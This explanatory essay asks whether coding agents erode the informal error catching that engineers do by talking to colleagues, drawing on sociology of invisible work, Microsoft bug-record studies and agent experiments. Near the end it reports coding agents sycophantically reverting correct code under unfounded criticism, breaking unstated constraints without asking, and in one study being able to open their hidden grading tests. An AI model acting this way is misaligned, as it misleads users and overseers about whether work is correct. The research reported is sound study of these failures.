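# Does automating engineering work remove the informal error catching that people did?

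## Informal error catching and the agents taking over the work

Software teams catch errors through formal checks, such as automated tests, and informally, by talking to each other and paying attention. AI systems now write much of the code at some companies, with much less discussion. It is still unclear whether this makes the software worse. The relevant research comes from the sociology of work, studies of programmers and of people who supervise automated systems, and counts of defects in AI-written code.

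In a hypothetical case, a developer at a payments company wants to shorten a timeout, the time a program waits for a reply before giving up. The program waits 30 seconds for a bank to confirm a payment, but confirmations normally arrive in under one second, and a 5-second limit would free the servers sooner. On the way to lunch, the developer asks a colleague why the limit is 30 seconds. The colleague remembers that one bank takes up to 25 seconds at the end of each month, and that when the program gives up early, it sends the payment again, so the customer pays twice. Nobody had written this down. The automated tests would all have passed, because they use a stand-in for the bank that replies at once. The developer drops the idea, and neither it nor the conversation is recorded.

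The lunchtime question led to an informal catch, meaning an error found through contact or attention that no procedure required and that usually goes unrecorded. A formal check is a required and recorded step meant to find errors, such as a test suite (a collection of automated tests) or a mandatory review by a second programmer. Some activities can involve both. A company may require a colleague to approve every change, which makes the review formal, but if the reviewer happens to remember the slow bank while reading about something else, the rule had little to do with the catch.

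Questions, handoffs, and anomalies noticed in passing are three common forms of informal catch, and each works differently. The developer's question to a colleague is an example of the first. A handoff occurs when work passes from one person or agent to another, who must understand it to continue. A tester who takes over the shortened timeout has to work out what should happen when the time runs out, and may discover that nobody has decided. An anomaly is anything that looks slightly off. For example, an engineer might open a graph for an unrelated reason, see that confirmations are slow on the last day of the month, and wonder why. Much of this informal catching draws on tacit knowledge, which is what experienced people know and use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot.

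### Work that nobody counts

Sociologists were studying this sort of activity long before coding agents existed. They call it invisible work, meaning work that the result depends on but that does not appear in job descriptions, metrics or records. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi and Engeström, 1998), the introduction to a 1999 special issue of *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* on the subject, distinguishes work done out of sight, work that managers wrongly take for routine, work by people whom others overlook, and informal processes that are in nobody's job description, such as open-ended meetings, casual conversation, gossip and storytelling. The developer's question on the way to lunch is one of these informal processes.

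In Nardi and Engeström's account, invisible work disappears because planners who reorganise a workplace start from what they can map and measure. They do not know that the invisible work is happening, or do not know its value, so the new plan allots no time or staff to it. Apple closed its company library this way. When the library's head showed it to an executive shortly before the cuts, the executive remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Technical people can also overlook their own invisible work. Nardi and Engeström report that the anthropologist Diana Forsythe found that artificial intelligence researchers described their jobs as programming and system design, and left out the meetings and conversations that the work depended on.

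One case in the special issue is close to this question because it involves automation. Michael Muller studied directory-assistance operators at the telephone company US West. Managers regarded the job as rote, and designers had planned a partly automated system around a standard call. Real calls varied a great deal, and operators used skill to help customers turn vague requests into ones the operators could answer. Muller and colleagues redesigned the division of labour between machine and operator to take account of this skill, and the new version beat the first prototype on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time per enquiry. The first design had therefore lost something, which the designers could recover once they knew what it was. Muller complained that the usual methods of analysing work "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out."

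Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (reprinted in German in Star's 2017 collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*) that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the choice of indicators changes with the setting. One example is a convent where outsiders ask the nuns to say prayers and there is always a waiting list. An elderly nun who cannot leave her bed can still say prayers from the list, so the convent counts her as productive, while elsewhere she would appear to have stopped working.

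Software companies usually track finished tasks, merged changes and defects found. A conversation that prevents an error adds to none of these counts and, if anything, looks like lost time. Star and Strauss describe a consultant who watches secretaries chatting and concludes that they don't have enough real work, when the chat is how they smooth communication between their bosses and speed up unusual requests. Nurses are a closer match for engineers, because everyone can see the nurse but part of the work goes unnoticed. Hospitals routinely threw away nursing notes once a patient had gone home.

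Much of what the secretaries and nurses do is articulation work, the effort of fitting people's tasks together. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a section of Geoffrey Bowker and Star's book *Sorting Things Out*, describes it as "work that gets things back on track in the face of the unexpected" and gives head nurses, parents and air traffic controllers as examples of people who do it. Articulation work overlaps with informal error catching but is not the same thing. Rearranging a release because a colleague is ill is articulation work, and it may reveal no error. But it requires people to be in contact, which gives them chances to notice that two parts of a system rest on incompatible assumptions. Star and Strauss cite the sociologist Jörg Strübing, who found that software designers depend on this sort of negotiation and that programmers do part of their work against the official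 structure of the organisation.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied the documents and models that organisations use to picture their own work. According to AcaWiki's *Making work visible*, a summary of her 1995 article, she compared them to maps, because somebody draws each one for a purpose and has to leave things out. The omissions get worse with distance from the work. Lawyers at one firm, for example, had a naive picture of a complicated task of interpretation that their own paralegals performed. The risk for software is that a manager who knows programming mainly through a task tracker will picture it as a stream of tasks that turn into code, and will therefore see an agent that turns tasks into code as a full replacement for programmers.

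None of these writers concludes that companies should record everything. Nardi and Engeström hold that visibility is neither good nor bad in itself, and Star and Strauss separate good invisibility from bad according to how much discretion and control it leaves to the people doing the work. Nurses at the University of Iowa helped to build a detailed classification of nursing work so that hospitals and researchers would recognise it. The same detail made closer surveillance and more paperwork possible, and nurses fought to keep some areas vague. Suchman makes a similar point about airlines, where ground staff track planes to coordinate with each other and management uses the same tracking to judge the staff. A developer may ask a colleague a naive question because nobody will record it, so logging every such question may lead developers to ask fewer of them.

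### From task to merged change

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. It consists of a language model and a program that lets the model search files, run commands and read the results. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, such as stopping the payment servers from running out of connections. The agent searches the codebase, reads the files that look relevant, chooses a plan, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message, revises the code and tries again, sometimes dozens of times. When the tests pass, it writes a description of the change and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. The company's automated tests run again, a person or another model reviews the proposal, and the change is merged if it is approved.

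An agent working on the timeout finds the number 30 with no comment beside it, sees that connections sit idle while they wait, and changes the 30 to a 5. The tests pass, the description of the change is accurate, and the reviewer sees a sensible one-line edit. The double payments begin at the end of the month, even though nobody skipped a formal check. The agent could have asked its user or searched old discussions for a reason, but a search finds nothing if the reason exists only in a colleague's memory.

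Agents can read a long file history in minutes, and they will read a written warning about the slow bank every time they are given it, which people don't always do. Unwritten agreements are harder for them. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of scholarly work with AI, describes a collaboration in which one party does not retain between sessions what the two had worked out together. An agent that learns about the bank on Monday may start on Tuesday without that knowledge unless somebody saved a note.

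This way of working has spread quickly. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), coding agents moved from research demonstrations to production use between 2024 and 2026. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed in October 2026 to go public, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

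That last number matters for informal error catching because, if engineers work roughly the hours they did before, each line can get only about a forty-fifth of the human time that a line got in 2024. Someone directing an agent may never see a line that they would at least have looked at if they had typed it themselves. Volume of code is a crude measure, though, and useful output has probably grown by much less.

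Writing code is also narrower than doing engineering. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported for the Associated Press that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from almost none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. About 90% of research and development involved what Anthropic calls collaboration, in which Claude does large pieces of work under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there in August, so a fair number of the handoffs are presumably between agents.

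Anthropic builds the tool and almost certainly uses it more heavily than most firms do. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* cites a broader report by the analytics vendor Faros AI, which covers more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Adoption of generative AI, including simpler assistants as well as agents, was associated with 21% more completed tasks per person, 98% more merged pull requests and 91% more time spent reviewing pull requests.

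### One question or three

The title question combines three questions: whether informal error catching disappears, whether anything replaces it, and whether more errors escape as a result. Each needs different evidence, and the answers can differ.

Whether informal error catching disappears depends on what engineers do when they direct agents. They may still ask each other questions, and might even have more time for it, or they might put every question to the model instead of a colleague. Finding out is hard because informal error catching leaves few records. Even the official histories of bugs at Microsoft omitted much of what people had done to resolve them.

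Something will probably replace the informal error catching. Star and Strauss, following the social critic Ivan Illich, argue that technical help shifts work rather than removing it, sometimes to the machine and just as often to other people. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* credits Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon with the same observation about the effort of coordination. In software, the catching could move to the agent itself, to a second model that reviews the first, or to the supervising engineer, who may be poorly placed to do it for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s as the "ironies of automation". A replacement may also do less than it seems to. Its usefulness depends on its catch rate, which is the share of the errors reaching it that it finds, and on whether it has a shared blind spot with the existing checks, meaning a kind of error they all tend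 to miss. For example, an agent that assumes no bank takes longer than 5 seconds to respond will write tests that assume the same.

The remaining question is about escaped defects, the errors that pass every check and reach users. A yes to the first question doesn't answer it. Informal catches could vanish without any rise in escaped defects if they rarely found much, if formal checks have improved enough to find the same errors, or if agents make fewer of those errors than people did. More defects could also reach users even if every lunchtime conversation survived, because there is so much more code.

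Whether defects rose or fell depends on whether they are counted per developer or per merged change. The Faros AI report that *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* cites also found 9% more defects per developer, alongside 98% more merged pull requests. If both figures are per developer, defects per merged change fell by about 45%. Users would still have been exposed to slightly more defects if the same proportion reached them. Neither figure is evidence of whether a conversation that no longer took place would have stopped any of these defects.

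## What bug records leave out

Defect counts usually come from a bug database, which is also an obvious place to look for signs of informal error catching. Each entry describes a problem, names an owner and logs every status change until someone closes the bug. Aranda and Venolia, in *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), compared such entries with what had actually happened. They took ten recently closed bugs from three product divisions at Microsoft, collected the documents and emails about each one, and interviewed 26 people. They also sent 1,500 Microsoft employees a survey about the last bug each had helped resolve, and 110 replied.

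For each of the ten bugs, the researchers began with the database entry and contacted the people who had last touched it. They followed up every colleague, email or specification those people mentioned, until they reached the point where someone first noticed the problem.

### Four versions of each history

Aranda and Venolia kept four versions of each bug's history to see what each extra effort added. The first uses only what software can extract from the bug record, such as owners, dates and status changes. The second adds emails and other repositories, which software searches for matching names, keywords and dates. For the third, a person reads all this material and works out connections that the software missed. For example, if someone notes in the record that another group's performance concerns will go into a separate bug, the person can guess that the two groups talked, look up who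 belongs to the other group, find their emails and track down the separate bug. The fourth adds the interviews.

The table shows how many events each version contained. An event is anything people did to pass on information or coordinate, such as sending an email or holding a meeting.

| | Bug record | Traces read by software | Traces read by a person | Interviews added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, a small bug | 11 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
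| C10, the largest bug | 17 | 78 | 149 | 220 |
| The seven smallest bugs together | 56 | 107 | 113 | 118 |
| All ten bugs | 103 | 315 | 519 | 617 |

Across all ten bugs, the record alone held about 17% of the events, and about 16% came only from interviews. But a few large cases dominate these totals. Of the 98 events that came only from interviews, 71 belong to C10 and 22 to C3, a failed build test that threatened to delay a release. C10 was also the only bug the researchers did not pick at random. They asked a customer support engineer for one that had reached Microsoft through a customer's complaint. Without C10, about 7% of events came only from interviews.

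For the seven smallest bugs, interviews added only 5 of the 118 events, and software reading the written traces would have found 91% of them. So most of what people did about a routine bug left a written trace somewhere, though only about half of it was in the bug record. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers stopped following a trail when people wouldn't take part or time ran out.

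### Wrong entries and missing reasons

The interviews contributed more than event counts show. In case C9, they added no events, but they showed why a tester had filed a bug that she suspected was a false alarm. In C4, the code repository showed a developer adding hundreds of lines shortly after someone found the bug. The developer had copied them from the code of a previous employer, which Microsoft had bought, and connected them to the new system. The old product would be a good place to look for what those lines assume, but the repository doesn't show that they came from it.

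The records were also wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. Even when Aranda and Venolia put together every electronic trace they could find, the result lacked important details in nine cases. Some records gave the wrong reason for closing a bug, or named an owner who had done nothing about it. Others omitted the cause of the bug or what had fixed it.

The survey results were similar. Respondents considered the stated cause incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 26% of cases, and said the same of the description of the fix in 35%. The official owner had driven the work in only 34% of cases, and in 10% the main people who worked on the bug did not appear in the record at all. These percentages are rough because the response rate was 7.3%. To Aranda and Venolia, Microsoft's records seemed at least as thorough as those of similar companies.

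### How the bugs came to light

Automated tests found four of the ten bugs and people found six. Testers trying things out without a script found three of the six. A Microsoft employee using the company's own product found one, a user of a trial version found another, and the last, C10, came from a customer complaint. Few of the six are clear cases of informal error catching. Trying things out is part of a tester's job, even if no procedure requires the particular test, and a customer who complains about a released product is reporting a defect that was missed before release. Two of the six also turned out to be intended behaviour.

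Two of the recurring patterns that Aranda and Venolia found in how people dealt with bugs involve informal contact. In "drop by your office", someone talks face to face with a colleague nearby to get information or try out an idea. In an "unexpected contribution", someone outside the group discussing a bug supplies new information or an alternative, which can only happen if outsiders learn of the discussion. At Microsoft they often learned of it through emails to huge lists of recipients. The researchers considered this very inefficient, but the emails sometimes reached the one person who knew the answer. One bug, C3, had 291 listeners who played no part in resolving it. An engineer who works through a bug with a coding agent usually has no such listeners.

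Communication between people can also cause a correct diagnosis to be missed. In C3 and C7, both failed build tests, someone diagnosed the problem correctly early on, but the others ignored the message in a rush of emails. An agent summarising the whole thread might have given that message more weight than busy people did.

None of this measures how many errors informal contact prevents. Every bug in the study had an entry in the database, so a conversation that stopped a mistake before anyone wrote the code could not appear. The 16% of events that came only from interviews is a share of the activity around known bugs, not the share of errors that people catch by talking. The survey comes a little closer, because 9% of the bugs had been under discussion for at least a week before anyone filed them. Aranda and Venolia also looked at one case of feature development but left it out because they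 decided it was too different. The developer who wants to shorten a payment timeout is making that sort of change, so the study may not describe such work well. It also covers a single company in 2008.

### Later studies and open source

Aranda and Venolia suspected that the gaps would be smaller in open-source projects, where people do most of their talking in writing, and they asked others to repeat the study. Much of the later research instead compares one electronic record with another. This takes far less work than interviewing people, but it misses anything people said and never recorded. Wilson (2021), reviewing *The Secret Life of Bugs*, complains that many papers based on such data never consider what the data failed to capture.

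The most studied gap is the missing link between a bug and its fix. Developers save changes to the code as commits and are supposed to note which bug a commit fixes, but they often forget. In the Microsoft survey, 23% of the bugs that people had fixed by changing code had no link to the change. *The Missing Links* (Bachmann, Bird and colleagues, 2010) examined what researchers miss when they rely on such links. Only someone who knows the code well can tell which unlabelled commits were fixes, so a core developer of the Apache web server went through all 493 commits from a six-week period for the study. Comparing the results with the recorded links revealed "serious and consequential problems" in the linked data.

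Companies can use tools to enforce the links. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, examined IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to name an issue every time they submitted a change. Even there, only 85% of 9,462 fixed defects had a link to code. Some of the others may have needed no code change, so developers may not have forgotten all the missing links. The linked defects also tended to be the work of more experienced developers, so the linked record gives a slightly skewed picture of who fixes what.

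Open-source projects without that enforcement do worse. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) reports that only about 60% of commits in six projects had links to issues, though some commits have no issue to link to. Bug records can also overstate the number of defects. In *It's not a Bug, it's a Feature* (2012), Herzig, Just and Zeller found that an average of 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug, because people had filed requests for features, documentation and tidying up as bugs.

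Git, the version control system that most programmers use, is an extreme case of bug records leaving out information that was available elsewhere. *Why Is There No Bug Tracker* (Hamano, 2012), an email from the project's maintainer, mentions a bug tracker that contained three issues. All the important communication took place on the public mailing list. A researcher using only the tracker would have learned almost nothing, but one who read the list would have learned much more than Aranda and Venolia could at Microsoft.

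Open source has private conversations as well. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes how developers discuss security holes on closed lists until they have a fix, so some commits appear without any public discussion. Bertram (2009) found that even teams who worked side by side and talked often used the issue tracker as one of their fundamental channels of communication.

### What an agent could recover

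When Aranda and Venolia did their study, software could not work out how scattered emails and notes fitted together. Language models can now do much of this. An agent with access to a company's email, chat, documents and code could follow the hint about a separate performance bug much as a person would, and it could follow similar hints for every bug in the database. It would help most in cases like C2, a security bug that lasted 408 days. Automatic searching found only the 11 events in that bug's record, while a person reading the same material found 138.

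An agent that read the traces as well as the researchers did would recover 519 of the 617 events, or 84%. Most agents would probably recover fewer, because interviewees pointed Aranda and Venolia to some of the emails, and few companies would give an agent access to every inbox.

Careful readers also draw wrong conclusions from written records. In C8, the researchers counted 15 people as involved after reading everything, but interviews showed that only nine were. In C5, the records suggested two people, but five were involved. An agent could make the same mistakes and send its question about a piece of code to someone who never worked on it.

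An agent may be able to recover a larger share today than in 2008, because more of the conversation is in writing. *Explainable Software Bot Contributions* (2019) contrasts the meetings, office chats and coffee breaks of the past with the mailing lists, code-hosting sites and chat programs that developers now use for much of their discussion. Transcribing video calls would increase the share further. But *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) still lists vague or incomplete bug reports among the main obstacles to fixing bugs.

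Bug records leave out what people only say aloud, or know and never mention. At Microsoft, most face-to-face events left no electronic trace, and in some cases these were the key events in a bug's history. The records would also leave out the colleague's knowledge of the slow bank.

### What agents' own logs contain

Agents leave much better records of their work than people do. A developer who tries four fixes for a bug may save only the last, while an agent can log every file it opened, every command it ran and every test that failed. *Agent ATO* (2026) presents a tool that turns such logs into timelines. An engineer can use them to check whether the agent looked at the relevant files before editing them and whether it tested the result, which is hard to tell from the finished change.

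Automation also makes some design discussions more visible. According to *Tracybot* (2026), developers now make many design decisions in conversation with an agent. The tool it describes stores the prompts used to plan a change, the agent's replies and the final instruction, and it can export the important decisions as separate documents. This leaves a transcript of discussions that developers would once have had, unrecorded, at a colleague's desk.

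Logs can only help if someone keeps them, and *TraceCoder* (2026) says that the history behind agent-written code is normally thrown away, much as hospitals threw away nursing notes. A stored log is also of limited use if nobody can connect it to what happened later. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that common tracing tools, by default, record an agent's actions without linking them to the results. The log of an edit to the payment timeout would be in one system and the complaints about double payments in another.

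Logs tend to record actions better than the reasons for them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an entry that records only that the agent selected a certain tool. Because the entry omits the alternatives, constraints and evidence available at the time, nobody can check whether the choice made sense. The same work recommends storing observations separately from interpretations. For example, a command's failure is an observation, but the model's explanation that a component is missing is an interpretation and may be wrong.

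Asking an agent to explain a decision afterwards is a poor substitute for the interviews at Microsoft. The tester in C9 could explain her false alarm because she remembered a suspicion she had not recorded. A fresh session of an agent typically has only the log and any saved notes, so its explanation is a new interpretation of the same material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes re-running a decision on the inputs the agent originally had from asking a model to invent a reason later. People also invent reasons after the fact, but they sometimes know things that were never recorded.

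Some information is missing from the log because nobody gave it to the agent. This includes what the engineer discussed with colleagues before typing the request, doubts the engineer had about the result but did not raise, and facts that neither the engineer nor the agent knew to ask about. A complete log of the timeout edit would contain everything the agent read and did, but it would not mention the slow bank.

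Such a log would still help after the double payments began. An investigator could see that the agent never checked how long banks take to reply, and could find the step where it assumed 5 seconds was enough. If a human developer had made the same edit, the investigator would have to rely on the developer's memory to find out whether anyone had asked about the limit.

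## Questions to colleagues

The developer who asked about the 30-second timeout knew that a reason was missing. Many useful questions turn up information the asker wasn't looking for. Suppose the developer had already settled on 5 seconds and only wanted to know which file holds the setting. A colleague may well ask "Why are you changing it?" and then mention the slow bank.

### How a question catches an error

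To ask a colleague a question, an engineer needs some knowledge of who worked on what, and has to explain enough of the task for the question to make sense. Besides answering, the colleague learns what the engineer is about to do and can object, correct a mistaken assumption, or adjust their own work to fit.

Asking a colleague can catch errors that the asker never suspected. A developer who writes a test or searches the codebase has to decide what to look for, but a colleague who hears the plan compares it with whatever they remember, including things the asker would not have thought to search for. This only works if the question reveals enough of the plan. A colleague who is asked in a chat window "Which file holds the timeout?" may reply with just a file name.

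LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, retell a case from Microsoft, based on one person's recollection. A developer traced an error on a web page through several layers of code until he reached a part he did not own. He knew that a colleague was working on a feature that touched it, so he walked over and asked about the reasons behind the code. A fix based on the answer didn't work. When he went back, the colleague realised that the problem involved something a third developer was working on. After all three discussed how the feature should behave, the third developer took over the bug. The first developer had been looking for the source of a bad value, but through these conversations the problem became a design question for someone better placed to answer it.

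Colleagues sometimes catch a problem that nobody had asked about. Another developer in the same study was building a small piece of functionality until a program manager suggested talking to a colleague, who turned out to be building it too.

A question to a colleague can catch an error only if somebody notices a gap. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote for a software engineering conference, Shaw (2026) repeats an example that Nancy Leveson published forty years ago. The software for a computer-controlled chemical reactor was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged after a fault. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the setting of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, and the reactor overheated. Both groups thought they understood the phrase,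 so neither had a reason to ask.

### What developers asked each other

In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) give the most detailed count of such questions. They watched 17 Microsoft developers in 90-minute sessions, noted what information each one looked for, and sorted the searches into 21 kinds. Some questions were very quick. For example, one developer yelled across the hall to ask whether "B" was a legal letter in a licence key.

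*The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010), a talk that reused the data, gave figures for 20 of the 21 kinds of search. Developers turned to a coworker in 83 of the 302 cases, about twice as often as to software tools, the next most common source. The table shows how five kinds of search ended. Where a row's outcomes don't add up to its total, the remaining searches were still going when the session finished.

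| Question | Searches | Answered | Put off or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the implications of this change? | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Is this problem worth fixing? | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Why was this code implemented this way? | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| What code caused this program state? | 31 | 11 | 19 |

Developers got their information from a coworker 13 of the 14 times they asked about the implications of a change, and 12 of the 16 times they asked whether a problem was worth fixing. These questions are the most likely to expose a bad plan, because the asker has to describe the plan. In one recorded conversation, a teammate proposed making something a single operation, and the developer pointed out a problem with the upgrade script.

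The answers may not have been very good. Ko and colleagues surveyed other developers, who doubted the accuracy of some kinds of information, including the value of a fix and the implications of a change. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right or what developers did with them, so the study shows how heavily developers relied on each other but not how many errors this caught.

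Questions about why code was written a certain way went much worse. Ko and colleagues found that in most cases, knowledge about design existed only in coworkers' minds. One developer said that long design meetings ended in agreement, but "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Fifteen of the 17 developers put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge. If the person who knew was away, the developer typically sent an email and was stuck until the reply came. But searches that involved a person were no more likely to be put off than the rest, so relying on people was not obviously worse than relying on tools.

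LaToza and colleagues had surveyed Microsoft developers a year earlier, and 66% said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Almost every team had a "team historian", the person everyone goes to with questions about the code. This was usually the person who had worked on the code longest, and often the lead developer. A historian who answers most of a team's questions also hears about many of its planned changes, so they have more chances than anyone else to notice when two of those changes conflict.

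Developers rarely wrote down the answers they got, so the next person had to ask again. Adding a comment to the code meant going through the full process for submitting a change, and some developers worried that their understanding wasn't authoritative enough, or that a comment under their name would make them the expert. Asking again wasted time, but it also let the historian hear about the next person's plan. Complete documentation would have answered the questions, and some of those conversations wouldn't have happened.

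The conversations could also cause errors. Developers averaged about eight unplanned face-to-face meetings a week with teammates, and 62% said having to switch tasks because of requests from teammates or managers was a serious problem. An interrupted developer has to remember goals and half-made decisions, and may introduce a bug by misremembering them. Nobody has counted how many bugs colleagues' questions prevent or cause.

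### Reasons that leave few traces

Shaw's keynote explains why an AI system may be a poor substitute for the historian. She distinguishes two kinds of unwritten context. Implicit context can in principle be worked out from other information, such as notes and old discussions. Tacit context is undocumented, and the people who hold it have often never put it into words. Both affect whether software suits its purpose, and the reasons behind a design often survive only as a project's oral history. Language models learn only from records, which hold what Shaw calls the "digital shadows" of this knowledge.

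Shaw's best evidence is a group of papers from a 2026 software architecture conference, in which researchers used AI to work out the design of systems from their code. They mostly succeeded in recovering the modules and the dependencies between them, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. She also mentions that Ford is trying to hire back senior engineers after losing critical knowledge in attempts to replace people with AI.

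The argument is about access to information, so it still applies as models become more capable. But an agent can use more than its training data. It can read a company's old emails, as Aranda and Venolia did for the Microsoft bugs, and recover a good deal of the implicit context. Asking the colleague is the quickest way to learn about the slow bank, but an agent could also see how long banks took to confirm payments from a year of payment logs, if it has access to them and checks them. The value of a well-informed agent depends heavily on how much of the missing context is implicit and how much is tacit, which Shaw doesn't estimate.

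### When agents ask and when they guess

An agent can also ask questions, but usually only of the user who set the task. It then doesn't choose the right colleague to ask, as the Microsoft developer did by going first to one colleague's office and then to another's. If the user is the developer who wants a 5-second timeout, they will say yes when the agent asks whether 5 seconds is right.

According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), clarifying questions help on underspecified programming tasks, but researchers know little about which missing information is worth asking for and whether users can supply it. In the paper's experiments, an agent asks a simulated user its questions before starting work. That suits gaps visible in the request, but an agent would come across the unexplained 30 only later, while reading the code.

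Some tests make asking easier than it is in practice. *ClarEval* (2026) takes short programming problems, removes part of each one or makes it vague, and tells the agent to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. This measures whether an agent can find a gap when told to look for one. A request to shorten a timeout to 5 seconds looks complete, so an agent that hasn't been told to look for gaps may not ask about it.

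Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *AM-Bench*. They made versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing, then ran five models in four different agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions, and some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

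Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average result for the same task with full instructions. On this estimate, answers would have allowed agents to finish much of the unfinished work, but most of the broken constraints would still have been broken. This implies that agents seldom asked questions in the runs where they broke a constraint. An agent can keep working without knowing about a constraint, whereas a missing goal stops the work and so prompts a question.

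The slow bank is a missing constraint in this sense, though most of Huang and colleagues' examples concern which tools and data the agent may use. There was also no human comparison. A person who has never heard of a rule will often break it too, but may mention the plan to someone who knows the rule, for unrelated reasons.

### Wrong premises

Agents also start from false beliefs of their own. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked the claims coding agents made while working. Only 5.5% of claims about what the task required were wrong, compared with about 14% of claims about how the code behaves or what a change would do. In roughly eight out of nine faulty claims, the agent had the right function or file but was wrong about something else, usually how that code behaves. Such a claim looks plausible to anyone who doesn't trace the code. A colleague who knows the code might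 spot the error at once, but only if they see the agent's reasoning.

An agent's tendency to agree becomes a problem when the user supplies the false premise. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. Programmers working in pairs typically spend much of their time discussing the logic of the code, but the agent rarely did this. It was confident about each change but gave way as soon as the developer disagreed. One participant said, "If I say that 'your change is wrong', it will revert that change".

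The agent also lacked background that the developers had. It once explained the code in a way that seemed to contradict what a project maintainer had written about the same issue. Developers who shared their own knowledge of the project with it resolved 14 of 22 issues, while those who gave it only the issue and its surroundings resolved 2 of 7. The samples are small, and the developers who shared knowledge may simply have known the code better.

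One participant got much more out of the agent by asking open questions instead of giving instructions, such as whether a change might have any negative consequences. The agent reconsidered its work, and together they resolved the issue and found unnecessary checks elsewhere in the code that the developer had not known about. This was an informal catch, with the agent in the place of a colleague. It happened because the developer left room for disagreement, which someone who is sure about the 5 seconds has no particular reason to do.

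Kumar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, but newer agents still give in too easily to unfounded criticism. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding tests in which a simulated reviewer complained about correct code. Depending on the model, standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of these complaints. When agents had to record, before reading the complaint, which requirements they believed they had met, the range fell to between 23% and 50%. Simply telling an agent to stand firm worked badly, since one model with such rules left the code unchanged after more than half of the justified complaints.

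A good colleague has to resist mistaken objections and accept correct ones. People don't do this reliably either, especially when their manager is the one objecting.

### Agents asking each other

Some companies now run many agents at once, so agents could in principle ask each other questions and get the same by-products. Destefanis and Aste (2026) tested how well this works in *When Agents Coordinate*. They gave programming tasks to teams of up to 16 agents, all running the same Claude model, and logged the messages and most of the file activity in 1,902 runs.

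The agents did ask questions. One task had only four parts, so in teams of eight, four agents had no part of their own. These four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

Agents did not always discover a mismatch by talking. In one task, an eight-step invoice calculation, the instructions for step 7 were to pass on the tax unrounded, and those for step 8 were to round every figure once, at the end. Teams of two and four succeeded nine times out of ten, because a single agent had both steps and could see how they fitted together. With eight agents, each had one step, and all ten runs failed over whether to round at each step or only at the end. Rounding came up in all ten discussions, and these teams sent more messages than the teams of four.

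The agents in the failed teams discussed the right topic, rounding, but never reached a decision that both sides followed. According to Destefanis and Aste, the teams lacked an agent responsible for the boundary between the two steps. In the Microsoft bug story, one of the three developers took the bug at the end of their conversation.

In another experiment, two agents received contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. Agents in the original runs could open the hidden tests that graded them, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment without that access. Teams of eight then succeeded in 138 of 184 runs (75%). This is only a rough measure of how often they caught the contradiction, because a team that noticed it could still fail by agreeing on the wrong rule, and a team that never noticed could pass by luck.

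Human teams have the same trouble. Shaw cites a project from 1995 in which developers tried to combine several reusable components written by other people. Those people had documented their components in good faith, but several had assumed that their own component would control the program's main loop. The test of agent teams didn't include human teams, so it can't show that agents are worse at this. It does show that letting agents message each other is not enough to replace what colleagues learn by talking.

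### Asking AI first

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. A prominent theme was that they now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee reported asking far more questions than before, 80% to 90% of them to Claude. A senior engineer found it sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

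About half said that collaboration in their team had not changed. The answers were not anonymous, people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part, and employees of the company that makes Claude are not typical. The models they used are more than a year old, so the shift has probably gone further.

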